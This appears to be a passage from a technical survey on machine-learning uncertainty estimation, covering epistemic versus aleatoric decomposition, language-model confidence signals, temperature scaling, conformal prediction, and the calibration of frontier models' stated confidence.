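Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict between possible predictions, while epistemic uncertainty should measure ignorance. If a model has no information about the probability of a positive result, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Total uncertainty is then one bit, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 count as aleatoric. If the model instead gives equal weight to just two probabilities, 0 and 1, mutual information is a full bit, even though the model has ruled out every value in between.

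In each of the last two rows of the earlier table, the two runs' probabilities differ by 0.2. Mutual information is 0.03 bits in the row where the runs predict different classes and 0.11 bits in the row where both predict the first class. A cut-off on mutual information could therefore flag runs that agree on the answer while passing runs that disagree.

Wimmer and colleagues are mistaken in another objection, that mutual information can fall when the plausible probabilities spread further apart around the same average. Such a spread leaves the total unchanged and, because entropy is concave, cannot raise the average entropy, so mutual information cannot fall. Their requirement that spreading must not reduce epistemic uncertainty also weakens their first objection, because it implies that the yes-or-no mixture should score at least as high as complete ignorance.

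Their experiments are stronger evidence against the usual interpretation. They trained ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of two image data sets. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, because the test images remain equally ambiguous. Yet the aleatoric estimate also fell in three of four cases. When networks trained on rectangles were given other polygons, almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace method, while both estimates rose with the ensemble. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the method as well as the input.

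Christensen and colleagues also found that when the runs are confident, the formula may have to label most of the uncertainty aleatoric, whatever its cause. Suppose two runs give (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). The average entropy is 0.23 bits and the mutual information is 0.05, and no other two runs with the same total uncertainty could have a lower average entropy. If there were ten runs, and nine gave (1, 0) and one gave (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction and total uncertainty would be the same, but the mutual information would be 0.19 bits and the average entropy only 0.10.

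The restriction applies only when the average entropy is at most 1/M bits, so increasing the number of runs, M, narrows the range where it applies. Christensen and colleagues proved the exact boundary for two classes and supported it with simulations for more. In their tests on small images, with networks of 4 to 41 million weights, larger networks were better at detecting unfamiliar classes, but the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. Average entropy often detected these classes better than mutual information did, although unfamiliar classes should mainly raise epistemic uncertainty.

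*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists some of the proposed replacements. One averages the divergence between every pair of runs. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this average has no upper limit, and it is infinite for (1, 0) and (0, 1). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* instead uses the variance of each class's probability across runs. The variance is 0.01 for both of the last two rows of the table, which removes the oddity there. But this measure still gives the certain yes-or-no mixture three times the epistemic uncertainty of complete ignorance, 0.25 against 0.083.

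*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of mutual information but keeps it because it has worked well in practice for choosing examples to label and for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. That is a reasonable argument for using it as a score, but a high value does not establish that more training data would help. Wimmer and colleagues found that total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly even where the split did not, so a developer who only needs to decide which cases to refer can use the total alone.

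## How is uncertainty estimated for language models?

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it works much like the classifiers in earlier sections. The next token is a letter, and the softmax probabilities of A, B, C and D serve as the confidence in each answer. Most users ask for free text instead, which has no fixed list of possible answers.

### Why free text is harder

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of that exact wording, not of the answer, which can be worded in other ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these wordings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.95,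 although the most likely wording has only 0.5.

An answer's probability also tends to fall as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.95 and a 20-token answer only 0.36, even if both make the same claim. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes this effect, but a doubtful year or name then has little effect on the average if the answer also contains dozens of predictable words.

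Many suppliers hide token probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) could record only the decisions and stated confidence of gpt-5.4-mini because the model's interface does not return these probabilities. Other interfaces show the 20 highest logits, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026) by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues.

### The signals and what they cost

| Signal | Access | Extra cost per answer | Graded answers needed to compute it |
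|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Self-check | Token probabilities | One short extra run | None |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | Text only | Several more answers, and grouping them | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | None |
| Probe on hidden states | Internal layers | Almost none | Hundreds or thousands |

In a self-check, the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Stated confidence is a number the model writes, such as "80%". A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict errors from the model's hidden states, the feature vectors it computes for each token. Laplace-LoRA varies the model's weights, so it needs even more access to the model than a probe does.

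Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy also takes the other answers into account. The developer samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the group shares. Suppose ten samples name the capital of Australia, each in different words. Six say Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. As ten different strings, they have an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Grouped by meaning, they have an entropy of

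−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90

If all ten answers were Canberra in different words, the entropy of the strings would still be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be zero. If six answers are Canberra, agreement is 0.6 however the other four are divided. Semantic entropy is 0.67 if those four are all one other city and 1.23 if they are four different ones.

Another language model usually does the grouping, so its mistakes affect the result. The sampling temperature also affects the result. Lowering it usually makes samples more alike without making them more accurate, although Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common claim that raising it always makes text more varied.

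Agreement is biased upwards when the same samples are used to choose the answer and to measure its share. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more common one in ten samples makes up 62% of them on average, although its true share is 50%. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) choose the answer with one batch of samples and measure its share in another. They prove that this lowers calibration error on hard questions, where the two most common answers are nearly equally common, and makes little difference on easy ones. With five commercial models, this method also had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in most tests.

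Like other methods that compare repeated runs, sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia gives answers that agree perfectly and have zero semantic entropy.

### When is a model calibrated over meanings?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether agreement among a model's sampled answers matches its accuracy. They sampled 50 answers per question on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, using models from four families with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly all tests when they answered directly. This held even for models with fewer than a billion weights.

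The proposed explanation is based on the training loss. Suppose a base model gives its main answer 70% of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Making every wording of the main answer slightly less likely would then reduce the log loss. Training minimises that loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement.

The improvement is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how often it will give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of this argument and conjecture the rest. The argument leads to two predictions about when calibration should fail.

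Training from feedback rewards preferred or correct answers instead of minimising log loss. If Canberra is right with a probability of 0.6 and Sydney with 0.4, log loss is lowest when the model answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, that policy gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always answering Canberra gets 0.6. A model trained for reward may therefore give the same answer every time and still be right only 60% of the time.

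Many of the models with such training were overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on preferences between answers was clearly miscalibrated. Older work found a related effect in Llama 2, whose chat version was more sensitive to how a question was worded than the base version, according to *Mapping from Meaning* (2025).

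The second prediction concerns long reasoning, where the model cannot predict its final answer in advance. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were miscalibrated, in the direction of underconfidence. This can happen if, for example, 60% of the reasoning attempts reach the right answer and the others make unrelated mistakes. The most common answer is then almost always right, but only 60% of the attempts agree on it. When models trained with feedback reasoned, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems.

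Reasoning can improve other uncertainty signals. Hu compared a Llama model with a version trained to reason before deciding. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities was 0.368 for the original model and 0.109 for the reasoning version. The reasoning version also made far fewer mistakes, which may explain much of the difference.

Some researchers prefer to correct calibration during training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for agreement that tracks correctness, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the model to make its predictions less concentrated. Both methods change the model's weights, so they are not post-hoc.

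### One temperature for content moderators

Hu tested recalibration on the yes-or-no task of deciding whether to flag a text as unsafe. The test used about 1,400 texts from seven public data sets, and roughly half of the texts were harmful. Six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion weights chose between options A and B and gave a confidence score from 1 to 10.

All six models were overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the texts and measured the ECE on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a gap of 9 between the two logits shrinks to 1, so a confidence of 0.9999 becomes 0.73. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision.

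The Llama model wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless texts both before and after scaling, and its ECE after scaling was still 0.118. Its original probabilities were well calibrated on harmful texts, with an ECE of 0.03, but very overconfident on harmless ones, with an ECE of 0.73. Temperature scaling cannot correct such a bias towards one answer, and Platt scaling could correct it only by changing decisions.

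Stated confidence was better calibrated than the unscaled token probability for every model. Token probability was better at ranking errors, and agreement among five samples was the worst. With the Mistral model, sending the less confident half of the texts to a person would reduce the error rate among the rest from 25.5% to 12.0%. With the OLMo model, the same step would reduce it only from 32.2% to 24.7%. An operator who has token probabilities should therefore use them to decide which cases to refer, and fit a temperature if the probabilities need to be calibrated.

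Jin and colleagues argue that a temperature fitted in one subject area does not carry over to another, which is a greater drawback for a general-purpose model than for a specialised classifier. Even small changes to the prompt can matter. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", four of 12 combinations of model and data set switched between flagging too much and flagging too little. The models were also small and fairly old by 2026 standards, so their temperatures are weak evidence of what frontier models would need.

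### Do hidden states contain more than the logits?

Probes have a good reputation because several studies found that they could use a model's hidden states to distinguish right from wrong answers, even when the model's text did not. Work from 2026 examines how much of that information is already in the logits.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, so the model seemed to contain information about validity that its answers did not reflect.

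However, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. The difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was nearly always positive. Moving the cut-off from zero, which requires fitting one number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. Most of the "hidden" knowledge in this task could therefore be read from two logits.

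Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a stronger comparison in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first combined everything available without hidden states, including the question, the text of the answer, token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence. Adding hidden states then raised AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions, but by only about 0.004 when models had to name entries in cybersecurity catalogues. The catalogue task left little room for improvement because invented catalogue numbers were easy to recognise. For one model, the numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98.

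Probes did better in *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), which tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on questions that require calculations from company reports. Wang sampled eight further answers to each question. When all eight agreed with the original answer, that answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time on FinQA, the larger data set. Among these unanimous answers, a probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best of the token-probability and self-check scores reached 0.55 to 0.63.

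With one of the models, a reviewer who checked the 20% of answers that the probe ranked most doubtful would find 45% of all errors, compared with 37% using the self-check's ranking and 20% checking at random. The probe's advantage was largest where the model had read the right figures from the report but used the wrong operation or got the sign wrong.

Unlike Li, Ma and Wang, Wang did not give the competing methods the text of the answers, so part of the probe's lead may come from features visible in the text. In a pilot test, a probe on a network with random weights had an AUROC of 0.63, which can only reflect such features. The probe's AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained it on one of the two financial data sets and tested it on the other. An operator with access to hidden states and graded answers from the same task has good reason to try a probe, but should compare it with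 a classifier that uses all the available outputs.

Semantic entropy probes use hidden states to predict semantic entropy from a single run instead of repeated sampling, though Wang notes that they do not match the sampled version.

The number of visible logits affects how much a customer can learn from them. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked image-processing models whether a certain object was in a picture, then tried to recover the object's colour from the models' hidden states or logits. For one model, they recovered the right colour 85% of the time from hidden states and 84% from a few dozen logits, but only 14%, close to chance, from the two logits for "yes" and "no". With only the 20 highest logits visible for each question, the figure was 37% to 48%. They did not test whether the additional logits help to detect wrong answers, but the result suggests that comparisons based on two logits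 may underestimate how much information the full output contains.

### Filtering the claims in a long answer

A biography or medical summary may contain 20 claims, 18 of them true, so a single confidence score for the whole text is of little use. Conformal filtering deletes doubtful claims and guarantees that the remaining claims are all true with a chosen probability.

A language model first splits each answer into separate claims. Each claim gets a confidence, for example the share of other sampled answers that support it. People check every claim in the calibration set. The score of a calibration answer is the highest confidence among its false claims, or zero if it has none. If an answer's claims have confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and only the third is false, its score is 0.8.

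The remaining steps are split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the filter keeps only claims with confidence above it. If a new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, the filter removes all its false claims with at least 90% probability, because that is the probability that they all have confidence at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the filter would keep the first two claims in the example.

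The filter can delete almost everything and still meet the guarantee, because an answer with no claims left contains no false ones and counts as a success. If ten or more of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim that every sample supports, the threshold is 1 and no claim can pass. Wang's unanimous errors suggest that this could happen in practice when the confidence comes from agreement between samples. A better score for each claim would preserve more of the text.

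The guarantee is also an average over questions, and it does not cover omissions. For example, the filter may keep a summary's correct claims about a drug's benefits but remove the sentence about its dangers. Checking the calibration answers is also laborious, since 99 answers with 20 claims each require almost 2,000 checks. Conformal risk control offers a less strict guarantee by limiting the average share of the original claims that are false and survive the filter. The method requires a quantity that never increases as the threshold rises. This share meets that requirement, but the share of false claims among the surviving ones does not, because it can increase.

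### How well calibrated are frontier models?

Stated confidence is often the only signal available for frontier models, so most recent tests use it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was newer than several models that did better.

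GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Reasoning seems to help, but the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so this is only weak evidence of better calibration.

Later models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six flagship models 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for every answer. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 83% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90 for most answers. Its average confidence for these was 94.5, and 95% of them were right. When the relevant documents were mixed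 with many others, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in this range had an average confidence of 98.4 and 81% were right, while Fable 5's had an average of 93.5 and 89% were right.

The largest errors appeared when a model predicted its own success on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed conjectures that were unclear or already settled, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%. In about three weeks it settled nine, or 10%, with computer-checked proofs.

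The estimates were still useful for choosing problems. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes its standard error is about 0.10, and some of the nine had closely related solutions. The request called for estimates of at least 50%, which may have pushed them up, so the test does not show whether the model would overestimate its chances as much if it could give any number.

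### How length and grading distort the results

All these measures require knowing whether each answer is right. For free text, a program or another language model usually grades the answers, and its mistakes look like miscalibration in the model being tested. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time. If the grader rejects a tenth of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, measured accuracy is 85.5%, and the model appears overconfident by 9.5 percentage points even though it is calibrated.

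Sánchez found errors of this kind. The grading program checked whether each answer contained a listed form of the correct answer, so it could reject "$8.4M" if the list had only "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, 72% of the models' wrong answers in the full document collection had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, the share was about 50%. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent overconfidence may therefore come from grading errors, although confident errors remained common under every version of the grading.

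An uncertainty score can look more informative than it is if it rises with answer length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that long solutions are wrong more often, so any such score will predict some errors. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free text, a classifier using only ten visible features of the answer matched or beat probes on hidden states. When labels came from a rough automatic grader, probes could also learn the grader's labelling patterns and so appear to detect errors, even on new kinds of questions.

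A stricter test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising hard questions. In the study of looped models, hidden states added little to predicting correctness across different questions once the comparison accounted for question difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

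## Which errors does each method miss because of the evidence it uses?

Every method in the previous sections computes its estimate from limited evidence about a case, such as the logits or the feature vector. If two cases provide the same evidence, the method must give them the same estimate, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. More labelled cases can improve the rule that turns evidence into an estimate, but any rule that uses the same evidence will still give these two cases the same estimate.

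Images A and B have identical logits and different features, so they show which methods this argument affects:

| Method | Evidence about the image | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Logits | Confidence 0.63 | Confidence 0.63 |
| Split conformal prediction, threshold 0.90 | Logits | First two classes | First two classes |
| Last-layer Laplace | Logits and features | Confidence 0.83 | Confidence 0.43 |
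| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 1 standard deviation | 8 standard deviations |

A method that uses features can separate A from B, but does not always do so. The Laplace approximation misses the difference if the training data determine the second feature's weight precisely, and the Mahalanobis distance misses it if an earlier layer has removed whatever makes B unusual.

A network computes its logits from its last-layer features, so two inputs with the same features also have the same logits, and all four methods in the table fail to distinguish them. Li and colleagues cite this as a reason that combining feature scores with logit scores is not a general remedy. When they put the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum-softmax score on a common scale and added them, some networks detected the Textures images better, but there was no clear gain on iNaturalist or the harder ImageNet-OOD.

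### Differences that calibration averages out

The cost of treating different cases alike has a name, the grouping loss. For cases with the same score, it is the average squared difference between each case's true probability of being right and the average for the group. In the earlier recalibration example, the classifier was right on 68% of the images like A (90% of the group) and on 20% of those like B. The group average is 0.632, and the grouping loss is

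0.9 × (0.68 − 0.632)² + 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.632)² = 0.021

A confidence of 0.632 is perfectly calibrated for this group, and no recalibration map can remove the remaining 0.021, which is about 9% of the group's Brier score. As before, the score is computed on the probability that the answer is right.

Nobody knows the true probability for each case, so researchers can only estimate the grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) divides the answers with a given confidence into subgroups and measures how much their error rates differ, which gives a lower bound on the loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) applies a similar estimate to image and language models and finds that error rates vary considerably among cases with the same score, even after recalibration. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, the grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss. A low estimate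 is less informative than a high one, because the bound can be far below the true loss if the subgroups do not separate cases with different true probabilities.

### What each family assumes and misses

| Family | Evidence | Main assumption | Promise | Characteristic missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Outputs on labelled cases | New cases with a given output are right as often as the labelled ones | Confidence that is right on average | An unfamiliar input with the logits of a familiar one |
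| Conformal prediction | Scores of labelled cases | Exchangeability | A chosen average coverage | Low coverage for one kind of input, offset by high coverage elsewhere |
| Laplace approximation | Curvature around one solution | A suitable prior and a posterior with one peak | Lower confidence where the data leave the weights uncertain | A wrong answer that all nearby weight settings share |
| Feature distance | Feature vectors of training inputs | Unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features | A warning about unfamiliar inputs | A new kind of object with familiar features, or an error on a familiar input |
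| Repeated runs | Changes in the output | Wrong answers are less stable | A ranking of doubtful cases | An error that every run repeats |
| Stated confidence | A language model's text | The stated number tracks accuracy | An estimate without internal access | An error on a question that resembles ones the model usually gets right |

The errors in the last column can be common. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers were as confident on pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, as on ordinary ImageNet images. Every logit score they tried was therefore close to chance at telling the two apart. They also tested a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, the scores also accepted more than 92% of inputs from a different task, which paired questions with possible answers.

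Methods that rely on disagreement between models can miss an error that all the models share. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, demonstrates this with a deep ensemble on artificial data that contained almost no noise. The networks shared a systematic error, so they disagreed little and the epistemic estimate was low. The aleatoric estimate was too high because the networks had fitted their own error as noise in the data.

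Suppose every network in an ensemble predicts 2 units too low for a certain kind of input. A network that also predicts the size of the noise will learn a standard deviation of about 2 for those inputs. The total uncertainty may be reasonable, but a developer would wrongly conclude that the data are noisy and that a better model could not help. The same paper argues that Bayesian priors and the regularisation built into Monte Carlo dropout also introduce systematic errors, so the problem is not limited to ensembles.

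### A fair coin and an unknown coin

Predicted probabilities can be correct and still not show how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Suppose one coin came up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and another has never been tossed. If every chance of heads was equally plausible at the start, the correct probabilities for the next toss are (0.5, 0.5) for both coins. The uncertainty about the first coin is almost entirely aleatoric, while the uncertainty about the second also includes complete ignorance of its chance of heads. No calculation that uses only the two probabilities can recover this difference.

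*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this double use of the uniform distribution and adds a further problem. Suppose we know only that a machine takes between one and two hours to complete a job. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that it completes more than 0.75 jobs per hour is 33%. If every rate between 0.5 and 1 job per hour is equally likely, the chance is 50%. Both distributions seem to express ignorance, but they give different probabilities. A Bayesian who chooses a uniform prior to represent a lack of knowledge has the same problem.

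*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) concludes that models should give richer outputs, such as probability intervals or credal sets (sets of probability distributions). The tossed coin might get an interval for heads of 0.47 to 0.53, and the untossed coin an interval of 0 to 1. These intervals clearly distinguish the two cases, but setting their widths still requires evidence.

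Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, show the same ambiguity in a trained classifier. They moved a test point from the middle of three overlapping synthetic classes, through the centre of one class and far out the other side. In the middle, the three labels are almost equally likely. At the far end, the label is practically certain, but there are no labelled examples nearby. On a scale from 0 to 1, the softmax entropy was 0.92 in the middle and 0.99 at the far end, so entropy alone could not distinguish an ambiguous case from an unfamiliar one.

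The size of a split conformal prediction set has a similar limitation. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, prove that set sizes give an upper limit on the average entropy of the true label given the input, which is the uncertainty in the task itself. With K classes and a large calibration set, the limit is approximately

h(α) + α × average of log(K − set size) + (1 − α) × average of log(set size)

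Here h(α) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability α. The first average is over the sets that miss the answer, and the second is over the sets that contain it.

For 1,000 classes, a 10% error rate and sets that always contain two labels, the upper limit on the entropy is 0.33 + 0.69 + 0.62 = 1.64, which equals that of an even choice between about five classes. Small sets therefore show that the task is fairly predictable on average, but large sets can come from either an ambiguous task or a poor model.

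### Full conformal prediction and posterior variance

What distinguishes the two coins is how they respond to new data. One more head raises the probability for the tossed coin from 0.5 to only 0.5005, but for the untossed coin it rises to 0.67. Full conformal prediction applies a similar test to every input, because it refits the model with each possible label in turn. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the resulting rise in a label's probability the model's formability and prove that, for a Bayesian model,

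posterior variance = average probability × rise after observing the label

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that one plausible model gives to the label, and let w be the average of p over the posterior. After observing the label, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by p/w, so the new average is E[p²]/w, where E is the average under the old weights. The rise is

E[p²]/w − w = (E[p²] − w²)/w = variance/w

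Suppose two equally likely models give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Observing the label makes the first model nine times as likely as the second, and the average rises by 0.32 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The original average times this rise is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which equals the variance, because both probabilities lie 0.4 from their original average and 0.4² = 0.16. If both models had given the label a probability of 0.5, observing it would have left the average at 0.5, and the variance would have been zero.

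The equation is exact only if the model has a posterior over its weights, each refit is an exact Bayesian update, the new label depends on the earlier data only through the weights, and the average probability is above zero. A real network has one set of weights, and refitting it usually finds one new set, so the product of probability and rise only estimates the variance. The variance measures disagreement only among the models that the prior allows, so it cannot detect an error that they all share.

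Refitting can nevertheless find disagreement that a Laplace approximation misses. Suppose 90% of the posterior lies around the trained solution, where every model gives a label a probability of 0.1, and 10% lies around a distant solution, where every model gives it 0.9. The true variance of this probability across the posterior is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8² ≈ 0.058. The Laplace approximation covers only the first peak, so its variance is zero. Refitting with the label can move the network to the distant solution. If training finds the best weights, this happens whenever the distant solution's log posterior before refitting was within log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, of the trained solution's.

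The result also explains why full conformal prediction sometimes gives larger sets than the split version. Full conformal prediction trains on more data, which improves the model and makes the sets smaller. But adding a trial label to the training data also raises that label's probability, even if the label is wrong. In the artificial problem, this rise was at most 0.13 for wrong labels at a point surrounded by calibration cases. At an isolated point, it was 0.3 to 0.4 for every label, and every label entered the set. On CIFAR-10 and a network of citations between papers, the split version gave smaller sets when there were few calibration cases, but its advantage shrank or reversed as their number grew.

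The difference between the two set sizes is a poor uncertainty estimate because it depends only on whether each label crosses the threshold. The estimated variance is more useful, and ranked errors about as well as the best existing methods on images and graphs, though softmax entropy did better on language tasks. In the image tests, Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the many refits by changing only a small classifier on fixed features, so two images with the same features would still get the same estimate.

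### Adding evidence to a conformal score

Conformal prediction can use a score from almost any other method, so it is a natural basis for combining methods. Tibshirani and colleagues describe it as a way to redirect a model's existing predictive ability rather than solve the prediction problem again. Any new evidence about an input therefore has to come through the score.

In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) applied ordinary conformal prediction to existing uncertainty estimates for a model's predictions of the forces on atoms. It used no new evidence about individual atoms and multiplied every estimate by the same factor, so it could not change their order. In lithium chloride, the rank correlation between estimated and actual errors stayed at 0.386. It rose to 0.589 when the factor depended on a description of each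 atom's surroundings. But their method fits this factor to reduce the mismatch with observed errors, and it gives up the exact coverage guarantee.

Other combinations keep the guarantee by fixing the score before calibration. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, use a regression network that predicts both an answer and the variance of the noise, h²(x). They add the last-layer Laplace variance to get

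v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

where φ(x) is the feature vector and Σ is the covariance of the last-layer weights. The conformal score is the absolute error divided by √v(x). Suppose the noise variance is 4 for two inputs, and the Laplace variance is 0.2 for the familiar one and 5 for the unfamiliar one. With a threshold of 1.8, the intervals extend 3.7 and 5.4 units either side of the prediction.

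On eight standard data sets, the Laplace term slightly improved the intervals. They were 1.3% narrower on average, with coverage still close to the 90% target, and the interval score, which is the width plus a penalty for missed answers, fell by 1.1%. For the 20% of test cases least similar to the training data, the width hardly changed, but coverage rose by half a percentage point and the interval score fell by 1.8%.

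One of their artificial tests suggests why. Two regions had the same noise level, but one had far fewer training examples. Even without the Laplace term, the intervals were 4.4 times as wide in the sparse region. The noise estimate must therefore have included much of the network's own error, as *Position* would predict. The Laplace term had little left to add, and a developer could not have read the two terms as separate measurements of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

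Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, combine the two methods differently. They train a regression network once, instead of retraining it for every possible answer, and use the Gauss–Newton curvature from the Laplace approximation to estimate how the weights would change. If the original prediction is f and the trial answer is y, the error that remains after the estimated refit is

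(y − f) / (1 + h)

where h is the Laplace variance of the prediction relative to the noise variance. For a trial answer 10 units above the prediction, the remaining error is 9.5 if h = 0.05 and 5 if h = 1. An uncertain model moves further towards the trial answer, so the method accepts more distant answers and gives a wider interval. The version they tested rescales the errors, which replaces 1 + h with its square root.

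They also tried a simpler combination, split conformal prediction with errors divided by √(1 + h). The table compares average interval width and coverage on data sets about yachts (308 cases) and proteins (45,730 cases).

| Method | Yacht, 90% target | Yacht, 99% target | Protein, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace alone | Width 1.7, coverage 88.7% | Width 2.6, coverage 93.9% | Width 9.4, coverage 85.4% |
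| Split conformal prediction | Width 2.6, coverage 89.6% | Width 10.0, coverage 99.3% | Width 13.0, coverage 89.8% |
| Approximate full conformal prediction | Width 1.6, coverage 87.4% | Width 6.9, coverage 99.0% | Width 10.2, coverage 87.5% |
| Split conformal prediction with Laplace scaling | Width 2.3, coverage 89.9% | Width 7.2, coverage 99.2% | Width 12.4, coverage 89.8% |

Laplace intervals alone fell well short of the 99% coverage target, probably because large errors were more common than a normal distribution implies. Conformal calibration corrected the shortfall. Approximate full conformal prediction gave narrow intervals on the small data set, where setting aside half the training cases for calibration is a serious loss. But it has no formal guarantee, because it only estimates the refits, and its coverage was too low on the protein data. Split conformal prediction with Laplace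 scaling keeps the guarantee and gave narrower intervals than the plain version in all three comparisons, so it is the safer choice when there are enough labelled cases.

A Bayesian model can also improve the shape of a prediction set. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (2026) allows a set to consist of separate pieces. At a fork in the road, such a set could include steering left and steering right but exclude steering into the divider between them. In a test where the answers had several peaks, allowing separate pieces reduced the average set size from 4.82 to 2.07. Calibration kept coverage reliable even when the Bayesian model was wrong, whereas purely Bayesian intervals could fall short of the target coverage. *CREDO* (2026) reviews similar methods that take the epistemic estimate from Monte Carlo dropout or other Bayesian models, and proposes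 one based on credal sets.

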